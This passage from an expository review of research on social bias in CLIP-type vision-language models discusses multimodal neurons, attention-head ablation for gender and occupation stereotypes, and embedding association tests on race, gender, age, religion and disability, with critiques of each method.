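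Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 pictures in this way for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90% of the pictures with activations over 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Pictures of close associates such as Mike Pence produced weaker activations. Four pictures related to black and gay rights produced strongly negative activations. Because four pictures were too few to rely on, the researchers also tested the top ten image search results for each of the two subjects. These produced negative activations too, mostly between −3 and −6 standard deviations.

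Blind labelling shows what a picture is likely to contain when a neuron has a given activation, but not how many pictures of a subject activate the neuron. Even if nine out of ten pictures with a very high activation show Trump, most pictures of Trump could still have a low activation, and they would be hard to notice among the huge number of other pictures near zero.

In an apparently random sample of 50 neurons, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several recognisable but unrelated things. One such neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%. They made these judgements themselves, and a looser or stricter definition of "interpretable" would change the numbers.

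### Regions, religion and race

Some neurons respond to a particular region of the world. A typical region neuron responds to the names of the region's countries and cities, its buildings, clothing and wildlife, its well-known politicians, and the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the region's location on an unlabelled world map.

To estimate the number of region neurons, Goh and colleagues looked at the five words that activated each neuron most. For 64 neurons, or 2.5%, all five were geographic terms. Including neurons whose words are only indirectly geographic, such as "hockey" for Canada, raised the estimate to about 4%, and a broader definition would give up to 8%. About 4% of the region neurons concern Africa, which has about 15% of the world's population. The model had three neurons for Africa, while some Western countries had their own neuron or even several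 for different parts of the country.

Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures for one of the three neurons, which they call the East Africa neuron, although the word that activated it most was "Ghana", a country in West Africa. The pictures with the highest activations mostly showed flags, country names and other national symbols. Those with medium activations, which are much more common, mostly showed people of African descent. Goh and colleagues suggest that this reflects the strength of the evidence. A Ghanaian flag is rare but is strong evidence of where a picture comes from, while a person's apparent ethnicity is visible in nearly every picture of people but is much weaker evidence. In practice, the neuron mainly detects ethnicity, which is not apparent from its top pictures alone.

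Other neurons link a region to a topic. An entrepreneurship neuron responds to California on a map, which is fairly harmless, but an immigration neuron responds to Latin America and a terrorism neuron responds to the Middle East. The terrorism neuron responds to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", but also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". OpenAI also reported, in a post that accompanied the study, a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and compared it to earlier incidents in which photo-tagging software made the same connection. The post gives no activation levels for this neuron, so it is unclear whether the two kinds of picture activate it equally, or how many other things activate it.

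Since a single neuron might be a fluke, Goh and colleagues checked whether the link between Islam and terrorism also appears in the whole layer. They turned words into pictures, recorded the activations of all the neurons for each one, and compared these vectors by cosine similarity. The raw similarities were useless because the neurons also respond to the black text and white background that every picture shares. "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, but many unrelated pairs of words would score about as high.

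A small invented example shows the problem and the solution. Suppose that there are only three neurons, that the first responds to black text on white, and that two words produce the activations (10, 2, 1) and (10, 1, 2). Their cosine similarity is

(100 + 2 + 2) / (√105 × √105) = 0.99

If the average over all words is (10, 1, 1), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the similarity drops to 0 because the two words shared only that average.

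After Goh and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of 10,000 English words, the similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was still 0.52, higher than between "Terrorist" and any other word that didn't itself contain "terror". This is good evidence that the association is spread over many neurons. But the test used pictures of written words, so it doesn't show that a photograph of a woman in a headscarf has an embedding close to that of a photograph of a bombing.

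### Why an image encoder has topics

Before CLIP, researchers knew such associations mainly from language models. Models trained on text place words on the same topic close together and also learn stereotypes about the topic. Goh and colleagues argue that CLIP's training passes these associations on to the image encoder. The text encoder can represent a caption by its topic, such as immigration. Training requires the picture's embedding to match the caption's, so either the text encoder must stop representing the topic or the image encoder must detect visual signs of it. For immigration, these might be a border fence, a crowd at a checkpoint or a person who looks Latin American.

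On this account, the captions matter more than the exact form of the loss, which rewards whatever occurs together. Goh and colleagues looked at an earlier version of the model, trained to predict the text word by word instead of matching it to pictures, and found its features "pretty similar". They reported this as an impression, without numbers, and the comparison was not the purpose of their study. Liu and colleagues' matched comparison of CLIP with DINO, which learns without captions, also supports this account.

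### How neurons combine into emotion words

CLIP has several dozen neurons for emotions and states of mind, but English has many more words for them. To see how the model covers the rest, Goh and colleagues worked out how much each neuron contributes to the match between a picture and a phrase such as "I am feeling bored". They simplified the last steps of the model to

score = (xᵀ W t) / (|x| |t|)

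where x is the list of activations for the picture, t is the embedding of the phrase, and W is a fixed matrix that links the two. For a given phrase, W t is a list with one weight per neuron. The score (before dividing by the lengths) is each neuron's activation times its weight, added up. If "bored" gives a weight of 0.5 to a neuron for relaxation and 0.4 to one for grumpiness, a picture with activations of 2 and 1 gets 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4.

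Goh and colleagues then searched for the few neurons that best distinguish each emotion from the others. "Bored" came out as relaxed plus grumpy, and "surprised" as celebration plus shock. Some combinations included neurons linked to social groups. "Pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture, "confident" one for overweight people, and "accepted" one for LGBT symbols. A neuron for mental illness was part of "stressed", "anxious" and "mad".

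Because the formula leaves out part of the model, they tested it on the model itself. For each emotion, they took the neuron with the largest contribution and raised its activation while the encoder processed a blank picture. The picture's score for the emotion word went up, which shows that the strongest neuron in each combination can affect the score. They did not report testing the weaker neurons this way, and they had removed some neurons from the combinations by hand, so the exact lists are less certain than the general pattern. A blank picture with one activation turned up is also very different from anything the model normally processes.

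### Does the model use what its neurons detect?

A neuron that responds to both Islam and terrorism doesn't necessarily make the model treat Muslims as terrorists, because later steps might not use its output or might cancel it out. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that a neuron for a sensitive topic could even help. For example, one of CLIP's neurons responds to hate speech, and it might help the model match a hateful picture with a caption criticizing it. A model can also have an association that no single neuron represents. OpenAI found no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP can often identify photos taken there.

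Goh and colleagues' experiments with misleading text come closer to showing that CLIP uses these neurons when it classifies images. They looked for neurons that respond both to an object and to certain words, and pasted those words onto 1,000 photographs from ImageNet. When the word was "trash", a classifier built on CLIP's features chose "waste container" 95.4% of the time. Dollar signs, which activate the same neuron as piggy banks, led it to choose "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. These neurons were a good guide to the model's mistakes. But adding text changes many activations at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect went through any one neuron.

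A more direct test is ablation, which replaces the output of one component with a constant. If the model relied on that component, its answers should change. Researchers have tested gender this way in a later kind of CLIP model, ablating attention heads instead of neurons.

### Splitting an embedding into its parts

Most current CLIP-type models use a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each into a vector. An extra vector gathers information about the whole picture and finally becomes the embedding. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for each patch, transforms the patches' vectors, and adds their weighted sum to the extra vector. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the extra vector and adds the result to it.

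Since every component adds something and none overwrites what is there, the embedding is a sum:

embedding = starting value + contributions of all heads + contributions of all MLPs

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to study the heads one by one. Each head's contribution lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so it can be compared with words just as a complete image embedding can.

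In this invented example, the table splits the similarity between a photograph of a female doctor and each of two descriptions into the contributions of three attention heads. It leaves out the rest of the model.

| Head responds mainly to | "a photo of a doctor" | "a photo of a nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Setting | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| People | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.23 |

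The model's answer is "nurse" because of the head for people. Suppose this head contributes an average of 0.04 to each description over all photographs. Replacing its output with that average, which is called mean ablation, changes the totals to 0.23 for "doctor" and 0.21 for "nurse", so the answer becomes "doctor". Mean ablation removes what the head contributes about this photograph but keeps its usual effect, so the rest of the sum stays in its normal range.

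Gandelsman and colleagues first used mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average, to find which components matter. They tested OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs. In ViT-L-14, ablating all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Ablating the early attention layers also made little difference, but ablating the last four reduced accuracy drastically. Most of the embedding therefore comes from the 64 heads in those four layers, 16 per layer.

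To label the attention heads, Gandelsman and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate about 3,500 general descriptions of pictures. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the description that accounts for the most variation in a head's contribution across pictures. It then removes that part of the variation and repeats the search on what is left. One head's list begins with descriptions of an arch, a triangle and an oval, and another's with descriptions of places such as Arizona and Alberta. The list for head 2 in layer 21 begins with "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man".

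The labels also predicted how heads affect classification. When the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, it often relies on the background and misclassifies waterbirds shown on land. Ablating the heads labelled as responding to places raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten randomly chosen heads instead gave at most 57.7% in five attempts.

The method gives many heads mixed lists that suggest no clear role, and it measures only what each component adds directly to the embedding. An early head could detect a person's gender and pass the information to later heads while adding little directly to the embedding, and the decomposition would attribute the effect to the later heads.

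### Heads that respond to gender

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) applied the decomposition to occupational stereotypes. It used the same OpenCLIP architecture, also trained on LAION-2B, and photographs from FACET, a benchmark in which annotators labelled people by occupation or activity and by perceived gender and age. Removing ten classes that the model often chose wrongly, such as "patient" and "student", left 25,416 photographs in 42 classes. The model classified 64.3% of these photographs correctly.

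The model's errors followed gender stereotypes. Of 179 female doctors, it classed 78.2% as nurses and only 13.4% as doctors. Of 180 male doctors, it classed 39.4% as nurses and 37.2% as doctors. It recognised 83.1% of the female nurses but 44.9% of the male ones, and classed 20.1% of the male nurses as doctors, compared with 3.1% of the female ones.

To put a number on such differences, Yasser and colleagues used Cramér's V. It measures how strongly two classifications depend on each other, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. The percentages for doctors correspond to these counts:

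| | Classed as doctor | Classed as nurse | Classed as anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (180) | 67 | 71 | 42 |
| Women (179) | 24 | 140 | 15 |

The first step is to work out what the counts would be if gender made no difference. The model classed 211 of the 359 doctors as nurses, or 58.8%, so about 105.8 of the 180 men should be among them. The actual number is 71. The statistic χ² squares each such difference, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results for all six cells, which gives 55.7. With two genders, V is then

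V = √(χ² / N) = √(55.7 / 359) = 0.39

Yasser and colleagues kept the wrong answers separate instead of combining them into one column, and got 0.399. The difference between men and women was statistically significant in 19 of the 42 classes. V was highest for nurses (0.450), followed by doctors.

They then looked for the heads responsible. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contributions over all photographs of people in that occupation. They compared this average with text embeddings for the occupation (such as "doctor" and "physician") and for demographic groups (such as "woman" and "female person"). They flagged a head as suspect if it passed two thresholds for at least one occupation. The average had to be distinctly more similar to one demographic group than to the next closest, to exclude heads that respond to people in general. It also had to be somewhat similar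 to the occupation, because a head unrelated to the task would give unstable results. Separately, they added the occupations and demographic groups to TextSpan's list of descriptions and checked whether the groups appeared among a head's best labels.

Four of the model's 384 heads qualified for gender, all in the last three layers. The table shows the results for doctors after ablating one or all four of these heads.

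| Ablated head | V | Women classed as doctor | Women classed as nurse | Men classed as doctor | Men classed as nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Layer 23, head 4 | 0.237 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| Layer 21, head 2 | 0.355 | 14.0% | 74.3% | 36.7% | 39.4% |
| Layer 21, head 10 | 0.356 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 37.8% | 38.9% |
| Layer 22, head 14 | 0.402 | 13.4% | 78.8% | 36.7% | 39.4% |
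| All four | 0.212 | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

With all four heads ablated, the model recognised 53 of the 179 female doctors, up from 24, and classed 99 as nurses, down from 140. Most of the women it no longer called nurses were now correctly called doctors. The answers for men barely changed. These results would be expected if the heads supply information about gender that the classifier uses to choose between the two jobs, but hard to explain if ablation simply made the model worse.

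Nearly all of the improvement came from head 4 in layer 23, the final layer (numbering starts at 0). Head 14 in layer 22 had no visible effect on the results for doctors, which makes sense given the labels Gandelsman and colleagues had found for it. The first three, starting with "A silver color" and "Play of light and shadow", have nothing to do with people.

The effect over all occupations was much smaller. V fell 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose slightly to 64.7%. As a control, Yasser and colleagues ablated four random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times. On average, V stayed at 0.381 (standard deviation 0.002) and accuracy was 64.2%.

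The overall V can't be an average over the occupations, because even the five highest values average only 0.336. It was probably calculated from all the photographs together, in which case it also includes real differences between the jobs of the men and women in FACET. If most of the nurses are women, a model that recognised every nurse correctly would still label more women than men as nurses. Zero would then be the wrong target, and a small drop in the overall V could hide a large reduction in stereotyped errors.

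### What ablation shifts elsewhere

Ablating the four heads lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 percentage points, the largest loss in any of the 19 classes with a significant gender difference. Accuracy rose in eleven of these classes, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. Yasser and colleagues attribute the loss on nurses to the same association that had lowered accuracy on female doctors. A model that tends to call women in medical settings nurses will label most female nurses correctly, and it loses that advantage when it can no longer rely on gender.

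Ablation had another side effect for craftspeople. Before it, the model recognised 41.5% of male craftspeople and 31.6% of female craftspeople, and classed 38.6% of the women as sellers. Afterwards, it recognised 38.6% of the men and 41.1% of the women. The gap of about 10 points in favour of men became one of 2.5 points in favour of women, partly because the model made more mistakes about men.

For these reasons, Yasser and colleagues use ablation to locate bias and not as a remedy, since it removes everything a head contributes, including information the model needs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*. In LLaVA, they replaced a layer's activations with those from a question about the opposite gender and measured how much the answers to questions about gender and occupation changed. They then scaled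 down some of the weights in six layers and measured the change in bias. The two results were only weakly correlated (r = 0.33), and the layer with the second-largest effect in the first test had almost none in the second. Six layers are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the example shows that a component can carry information about gender without being a good place to intervene.

### Were the heads chosen to fit the result?

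The weakest point in the design is how Yasser and colleagues set the two thresholds. They tried 2,400 combinations, ablated the heads each one selected, and kept the combination with the lowest V among those that did not reduce accuracy. They then reported V for the same photographs. Even if ablation only changed V at random, the best of many attempts would look like an improvement.

They acknowledge the risk of circularity but give three reasons why it should be limited. First, the search chose thresholds rather than individual heads, and the heads' scores did not depend on the ablation results. Second, random heads from the same layers had no comparable effect. Third, the TextSpan labels and the shift from "nurse" to "doctor" support the result, and neither was used in the search.

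The comparison with random heads is weaker than it looks, because nobody searched through thousands of random sets for the best one. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, since the drop of 0.019 is more than nine times the standard deviation of the random runs. Many of the 2,400 combinations also probably selected the same heads, so the search compared fewer distinct sets. The drop may still be somewhat exaggerated. Choosing the thresholds on one half of FACET and testing them on the other would have shown by how much.

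Better support comes from an earlier study, *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which used different pictures and a different way of choosing heads. It had already tried to identify the components responsible for demographic bias in this kind of model, although Yasser and colleagues wrote a year later that no one had. Yeo, Mao and colleagues used generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. For the occupations with the largest gender gaps, they compared how much each head contributed when the model was wrong and when it was right. A head that contributed more to the wrong answers was a candidate for carrying gender information.

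Yeo and colleagues' top candidate for ViT-L-14 was also head 4 in layer 23. TextSpan's labels for it include "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". They used 25 occupations to choose the heads and the other 152 to test them. Ablation alone reduced the average accuracy gap between men and women from 12.9 to 10.7 percentage points, and from 54.7 to 43.7 points in the ten most biased occupations. They did not test ablating random heads alone, so these reductions have no direct control. But two studies that used different pictures and selection methods are unlikely to have picked the same head out of 384 by chance.

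The evidence that the model uses these heads is therefore fairly strong for gender and occupation. It doesn't extend to the neurons for terrorism or immigration, which are in OpenAI models with a different architecture and which Goh and colleagues did not ablate.

### Age

Yasser and colleagues repeated the procedure for age, with much less success. Age made a significant difference in only 7 of the 42 classes, so there was less bias to find. Three heads qualified, and ablating them lowered the overall V for age from 0.224 to 0.222, while ablating random heads raised it to 0.226 on average.

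The largest age difference was among guards, where the model recognised 89.3% of the young ones and 44.8% of the older ones. Ablation did not improve its accuracy on older guards, and V for the class rose from 0.238 to 0.247. However, FACET has only 29 older guards in this set, so one photograph changes their accuracy by more than three points.

One of the three heads was again head 4 in layer 23. Besides the two labels about women and men, its labels include "A photo of a young person" and "Playful siblings", which suggests that it responds to several visible traits of people, not only gender. Ablating it alone reduced the gender difference among doctors but slightly increased the age difference among guards.

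Yasser and colleagues suggest that the model spreads information about age over many components. They also allow for the simpler explanation that their ranking works less well for age. The ranking depends on text embeddings for "young", "middle-aged" and "older", and if CLIP doesn't separate these words as clearly as "man" and "woman", it could miss the heads that matter.

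## Stereotyped associations between images and words

Unlike the ablation experiments, which changed CLIP's internals, most studies of its social bias leave the model unchanged and use a method from psychology to measure stereotyped associations in its embeddings.

### From reaction times to cosine similarity

Psychologists introduced the implicit association test in 1998 to measure attitudes that people may not report. Participants sort faces and symbols with two keys. In one round, White faces share a key with American symbols, and Asian faces share the other key with foreign symbols. In the next round, the faces switch keys. Researchers score faster sorting in the first round as an association between being White and being American. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the test to word embeddings, using cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

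For CLIP, the embedding association test needs two sets of images and two sets of words, A and B. Each image w gets a score

s(w) = mean similarity of w to the words in A − mean similarity of w to the words in B

The effect size d is the difference between the two image sets' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores, as in Steed and Caliskan's test of image-only models.

Suppose A contains "we" and "our" and B contains "they" and "other". Two White faces score 0.00 and −0.02, and two Asian faces score −0.02 and −0.04. The group means are −0.01 and −0.03, the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.0163, and d = 0.02/0.0163 = 1.22. The test only compares the groups with each other, so the effect is large and positive even though no face is closer to the "we" words than to the "they" words.

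A researcher who runs such a test has to choose the images, the words and the wording of the prompts. The Chicago Face Database contains photos of 597 volunteers who stated their own race and who face the camera with a neutral expression, in identical grey T-shirts, against a white background. Pictures from Flickr or Google show people in all kinds of clothes and places, so a difference between groups may come from the clothes or setting rather than the people. When a test contrasts two lists of words, the result doesn't show which list caused the difference. Most researchers use the same "a photo of a" phrasing for prompts as in zero-shot classification, because few of CLIP's training captions were single words.

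### American identity and whiteness

In 2005 the psychologists Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji reported that Americans found it easier to pair American symbols with White faces than with Asian ones. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) adapted two of Devos and Banaji's studies to CLIP and two related models, SLIP and BLIP. SLIP adds a training goal that uses only pictures, and BLIP can also answer questions and write captions. The faces came from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers were all recruited in the United States.

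The first test contrasts eight in-group words, such as "we" and "familiar", with eight out-group words, such as "they" and "other". The remaining tests each use one sentence, such as "a photo of someone who is patriotic". The table gives CLIP's effect sizes, which are positive if the words are closer to White faces than to the other group's faces.

| Words | White and Asian | White and Black | White and Latino |
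|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words, not "they" words | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| Is patriotic | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Is an immigrant to America | −1.19 | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| Treats people of all races and backgrounds equally | −1.31 | −1.96 | −0.37 |

All three models placed White faces closer to the "we" words than Asian faces, with effect sizes from 0.46 to 0.64. The other comparisons were less consistent. BLIP and SLIP showed a difference between White and Black faces on this test, but CLIP did not. SLIP also placed Latino faces closer to the "we" words than White faces.

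Devos and Banaji's participants saw White Americans as less committed to equal treatment than Asian or African Americans, and Wolfe and Caliskan consider the last row a match. A simpler explanation could be that CLIP is matching faces to the topic of race, not to the trait. The sentence contains the word "races", and captions that discuss race probably accompany pictures of people of colour more often than pictures of White people. SLIP's results were in the opposite direction, with effect sizes of 0.84 for Asian and 1.05 for Black faces.

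Some of CLIP's associations with places reflect real demographics. Wolfe and Caliskan selected, from 432 faces (108 from each group), the 108 that best matched "a photo of someone who lives in" each state. The groups' shares of the selected faces tracked census figures (R² = 0.74). The number of Black faces selected for a state also correlated with its White residents' average bias on the implicit association test (0.64), slightly more than the state's actual Black population share did (0.60). Wolfe and Caliskan suggest a link between bias and how strongly people associate a state with Black Americans, but with 51 data points, a difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

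They then tested such models in use. When asked "Is this person an American?", BLIP answered yes for 96.7% of the White volunteers, 68.5% of the Black, 61.1% of the Latino and 2.8% of the Asian ones. When asked which state the person lived in, it named an American state for every White volunteer but answered "China" for 53.2% of the Asian ones. Its captions never mentioned that someone was White, but they mentioned the race of Asian volunteers up to 36.7% of the time and of Black volunteers up to 18.3%, depending on how much variety the settings allowed.

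CLIP can steer an image generator. VQGAN-CLIP, an early system of this kind, changes a picture step by step to increase its similarity to a prompt. Wolfe and Caliskan gave it each volunteer's photograph and the prompt "an American person", then measured the brightness of the forehead as the picture changed. For Black volunteers, brightness rose by 35% over the first 80 steps. The peak increase was 20.4% for Latino, 15.7% for White and 13% for Asian volunteers. Later steps added flags, bald eagles and long blonde hair.

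White faces became lighter too, so some of the change may come from the generator, which had learned from paintings, rather than from the word "American". Running the generator with the prompt "a person" would separate the two effects. BLIP's answers are harder to explain in other ways, because the photographs were uniform and the differences were large. But both systems date from the early 2020s, and current chatbots and image generators work differently.

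### The unmarked person

Linguists call a word marked if it carries an element that the default form lacks, as "lioness" does compared with "lion". In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), Wolfe and Caliskan tested whether CLIP similarly treats some people as the default. They used CLIP to compare 86,744 faces from FairFace, a dataset labelled by perceived race, gender and age, with the prompt "a photo of a person" and with seven prompts that also name a race. If the plain prompt was the closest match for a face, they counted that person as unmarked by race.

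CLIP matched White faces to "a person" rather than to a racial or ethnic label 47.9% of the time. The share was about 17% for Middle Eastern faces and 5% or less for each of the other five groups. When the alternatives were gender labels, CLIP matched 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women to "a person". When the alternatives were age labels, it did so for more than half of the people in their thirties but for only 6.7% of those over 70. Women received age labels at younger ages than men did. Among people in their fifties, CLIP matched 47.4% of the men and 25.3% of the women to "a person" rather than to an age label.

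These percentages depend on the competing prompts. Few people write "a photo of a male person", and "a photo of a man" might have scored higher than the plain prompt much more often. The result for race probably has a similar cause. Web captions seldom say that someone is White, so "a photo of a White person" is a weak match even for White faces. The finding is still valid, because marking means leaving out what the writer takes for granted.

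Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how similar the image embeddings within each group are to each other. The average cosine similarity between two faces was 0.573 for White people and 0.626 for Indian people, and 0.566 for men and 0.592 for women. They conclude that CLIP gives more weight to the shared characteristic in groups with higher similarity. More uniform photographs of a group would also raise its similarity, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of prompts.

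*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) repeated the prompt comparison on two sets of real photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, and on a set of synthetic faces. Results were similar for the real and synthetic faces, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to FairFace.

### Mixed-race faces

Under the "one-drop rule" in the United States, people with any known Black ancestry counted as Black. This is an example of hypodescent, the habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the minority group. Psychologists have studied hypodescent by morphing one face into another and asking people to classify the images in between.

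Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, repeated this experiment with CLIP. They used an image generator to blend Asian, Black and Latino faces from the Chicago Face Database into White faces of the same gender, in steps of 5%. Each combination had 1,000 series of 21 pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures that CLIP placed closer to the minority label than to the White label when the minority face made up half or a quarter of the blend.

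| Blend | Women, half | Women, a quarter | Men, half | Men, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and White | 89.1 | 52.7 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
| Black and White | 69.7 | 18.6 | 53.8 | 10.8 |
| Latino and White | 75.8 | 50.3 | 45.2 | 19.9 |

The effect is strong for women and mostly absent for men. The 53.8% for Black and White men is close to an even split, and the 1,000 series reuse the same few hundred faces, so they provide less information than 1,000 independent series would. In studies of people, psychologists have found a stronger effect for men. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that captions describe women's looks more often than men's, which could make CLIP more sensitive to women's features.

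The similarity scores behind the table show how CLIP chose these labels. Across a series of pictures running from a Black face to a White one, the similarity of the Black label fell steadily, while that of the White label hardly changed. Across all pictures, the White label's similarity had correlations of 0.60 to 0.82 with that of "a photo of a person", compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the minority labels. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP treats White as the default and identifies other groups by how far they depart from it.

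If one label's similarity stays nearly constant, however, the switching point depends heavily on its level. In an invented example, the similarity of the Black label falls evenly from 0.30 to 0.25 as a Black face is blended into a White one, while that of the White label stays at 0.27. The two are equal when 40% of the blend still comes from the Black face, so CLIP labels the halfway picture "Black". If a different wording raises the White label to 0.28, they are equal at 60%, and CLIP labels the halfway picture "White", even though it encodes the face the same way as before.

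The choice of labels also affects the result. When Wolfe and colleagues added "a photo of a mixed race person", this label had the highest average similarity to the images in the middle of the series between Black and White men. But it matched the Black end of the series better than the White end, so CLIP was not simply detecting a blend. The experiment tested only one CLIP model, and an image generated halfway between two faces may not look halfway to people.

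Wolfe and colleagues also used the same pictures to test associations with pleasantness, comparing the faces with 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "murder" and "filth". The closer a face was to the Black label, the closer it was to the unpleasant words, with correlations of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. The correlation was negative for the Asian label (−0.43 for men and −0.22 for women) and close to zero for the Latino label. To check the measure, they applied it to 900 pictures that people had rated for pleasantness. The scores and ratings correlated at 0.77, which is good evidence that the word lists measure pleasantness.

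### Sexual objectification of women

In psychology, sexual objectification means treating a person as a body and disregarding qualities such as emotions. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested eight of OpenAI's CLIP models and one open model trained on LAION-400M. They used pictures of ten White women from the waist up, each with the same set of emotional expressions in a black shirt and in a black bra. For a woman who looks angry, the test measures whether the model favors "angry woman" over "woman" more when she wears the shirt than when she wears the bra. The test used 20 pictures for each type of clothing and 30 prompts for each set of words.

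The table shows the effect sizes for strongly expressed emotions in four of the nine models. Positive values mean that CLIP associates the emotion more with the clothed pictures, and an asterisk marks significant results.

| Model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 1.09* | 0.95* | 0.22 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −1.08* |
| OpenAI RN50x4 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
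| Open model, LAION-400M | 1.37* | 1.61* | 1.26* |

Seven of the nine models showed a significant effect for anger and five for sadness. Most showed none for happiness, and ViT-L/14 showed the reverse effect. The open model had the largest effect for all three emotions.

Because the same women appear in both sets of pictures, differences between faces can't explain the results. But the database contains no men, so the test can't show that CLIP treats women differently from men. CLIP might also associate a man less with anger when he is bare-chested, because captions for such pictures tend to be about something else. Maps of the image regions that contributed most to the similarity support this simpler explanation. They covered only the face in the clothed pictures, and the face and chest in the others.

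A second experiment compared women with men. Wolfe and colleagues collected 20 pictures each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google, excluding sexually suggestive ones. They measured how closely each model associated the pictures with job titles and with sexual phrases such as "person to kiss". Relative to job titles, the sexual phrases were more closely associated with pictures of women than with pictures of men in eight of the nine models for chief executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists, with effect sizes up to 1.20.

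These numbers don't establish that CLIP associates the women with sex. If pictures of women and men both had a similarity of 0.18 to the sexual phrases, but the women's had a similarity of 0.24 to the job titles and the men's 0.26, subtracting the job similarity from the sexual one would give −0.06 for women and −0.08 for men. In that case d would be positive only because CLIP associates the job titles more with men. Separate results for the two lists would show which of them produces the difference.

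The evidence from image generators is more direct. Wolfe and colleagues used prompts that gave only an age from 12 to 18 and the word "girl" or "boy". An automatic detector classed up to 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's pictures of girls as sexualised, and up to 42% of those from Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder. The share for boys never exceeded 9%. Two people checked 200 of the pictures, all from prompts for age 18, and each judged more of them to be sexualised than the detector had.

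### Religion, nationality, disability and sexual orientation

Most of this research is about gender and race, partly because suitable pictures are easy to find. Janghorbani and de Melo (2023), in *Multi-Modal Bias*, built the MMBias benchmark for 14 other groups, with 250 Flickr photographs for each. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to compare the photographs with 60 positive and 60 negative words. In this table, a positive effect size means that the first group is closer to the negative words.

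| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Muslim and Christian | 1.72 |
| Jewish and Christian | 1.69 |
| Muslim and Jewish | 0.47 |
| Arab and American | 1.28 |
| Mexican and American | 1.13 |
| Chinese and American | 0.89 |
| Mental disability and no disability | 1.48 |
| Physical disability and no disability | 1.25 |
| LGBTQ and heterosexual | 1.67 |

These effect sizes are close to the maximum of 2, but they may partly reflect the words and pictures used. The closest words for Christianity included "saint", "saintly" and "blessing". These count as positive, but they also describe religious pictures, and much Christian art shows saints. For physical disability, the closest words were "paralyzed" and "crippled", which count as negative but can describe what is visible. Such matches would raise the effect size even if the model had no prejudice.

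Other matches are harder to defend. The closest words for Mexican people were "undocumented", "greed" and "illegal", none of which a photograph can show. "Terrorist" was the closest word for Arab people and the second closest for Islam, which is consistent with Goh and colleagues' finding of a neuron for Islam and terrorism in a different CLIP model. However, the pictures came from Flickr keyword searches, so if the results for one group include more scenes of conflict or poverty, the test also measures what photographers chose to show.

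Longer word lists let researchers look for associations that nobody thought to test. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words sorted into ten types of bias. Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) audited CLIP's associations between gender and words for character and occupations, and also found stereotypes. Such studies are better at finding possible biases than at explaining them, because among hundreds of words, some will be strongly associated with one group by chance or because of a few pictures.

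Broad group labels can also hide differences within a group. MMBias treats people from all Arab countries as one nationality, and FairFace has a single label for everyone of Indian ancestry. A test that uses the FairFace label can't show whether CLIP associates different things with people from Kerala and people from Punjab.

### Changing one feature of a face at a time

If the women in a dataset smile more than the men, CLIP may place the women closer to "friendly" because of the smiles. Hausladen and colleagues avoided this problem with synthetic faces. An image generator produced 100 starting faces and turned each into six versions, a woman and a man who were Asian, Black or White and otherwise looked as similar as possible. It then varied age, smile, lighting and head position separately, which gave 30 pictures per version and 18,000 in total. Human raters had checked that each change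 altered what it was meant to.

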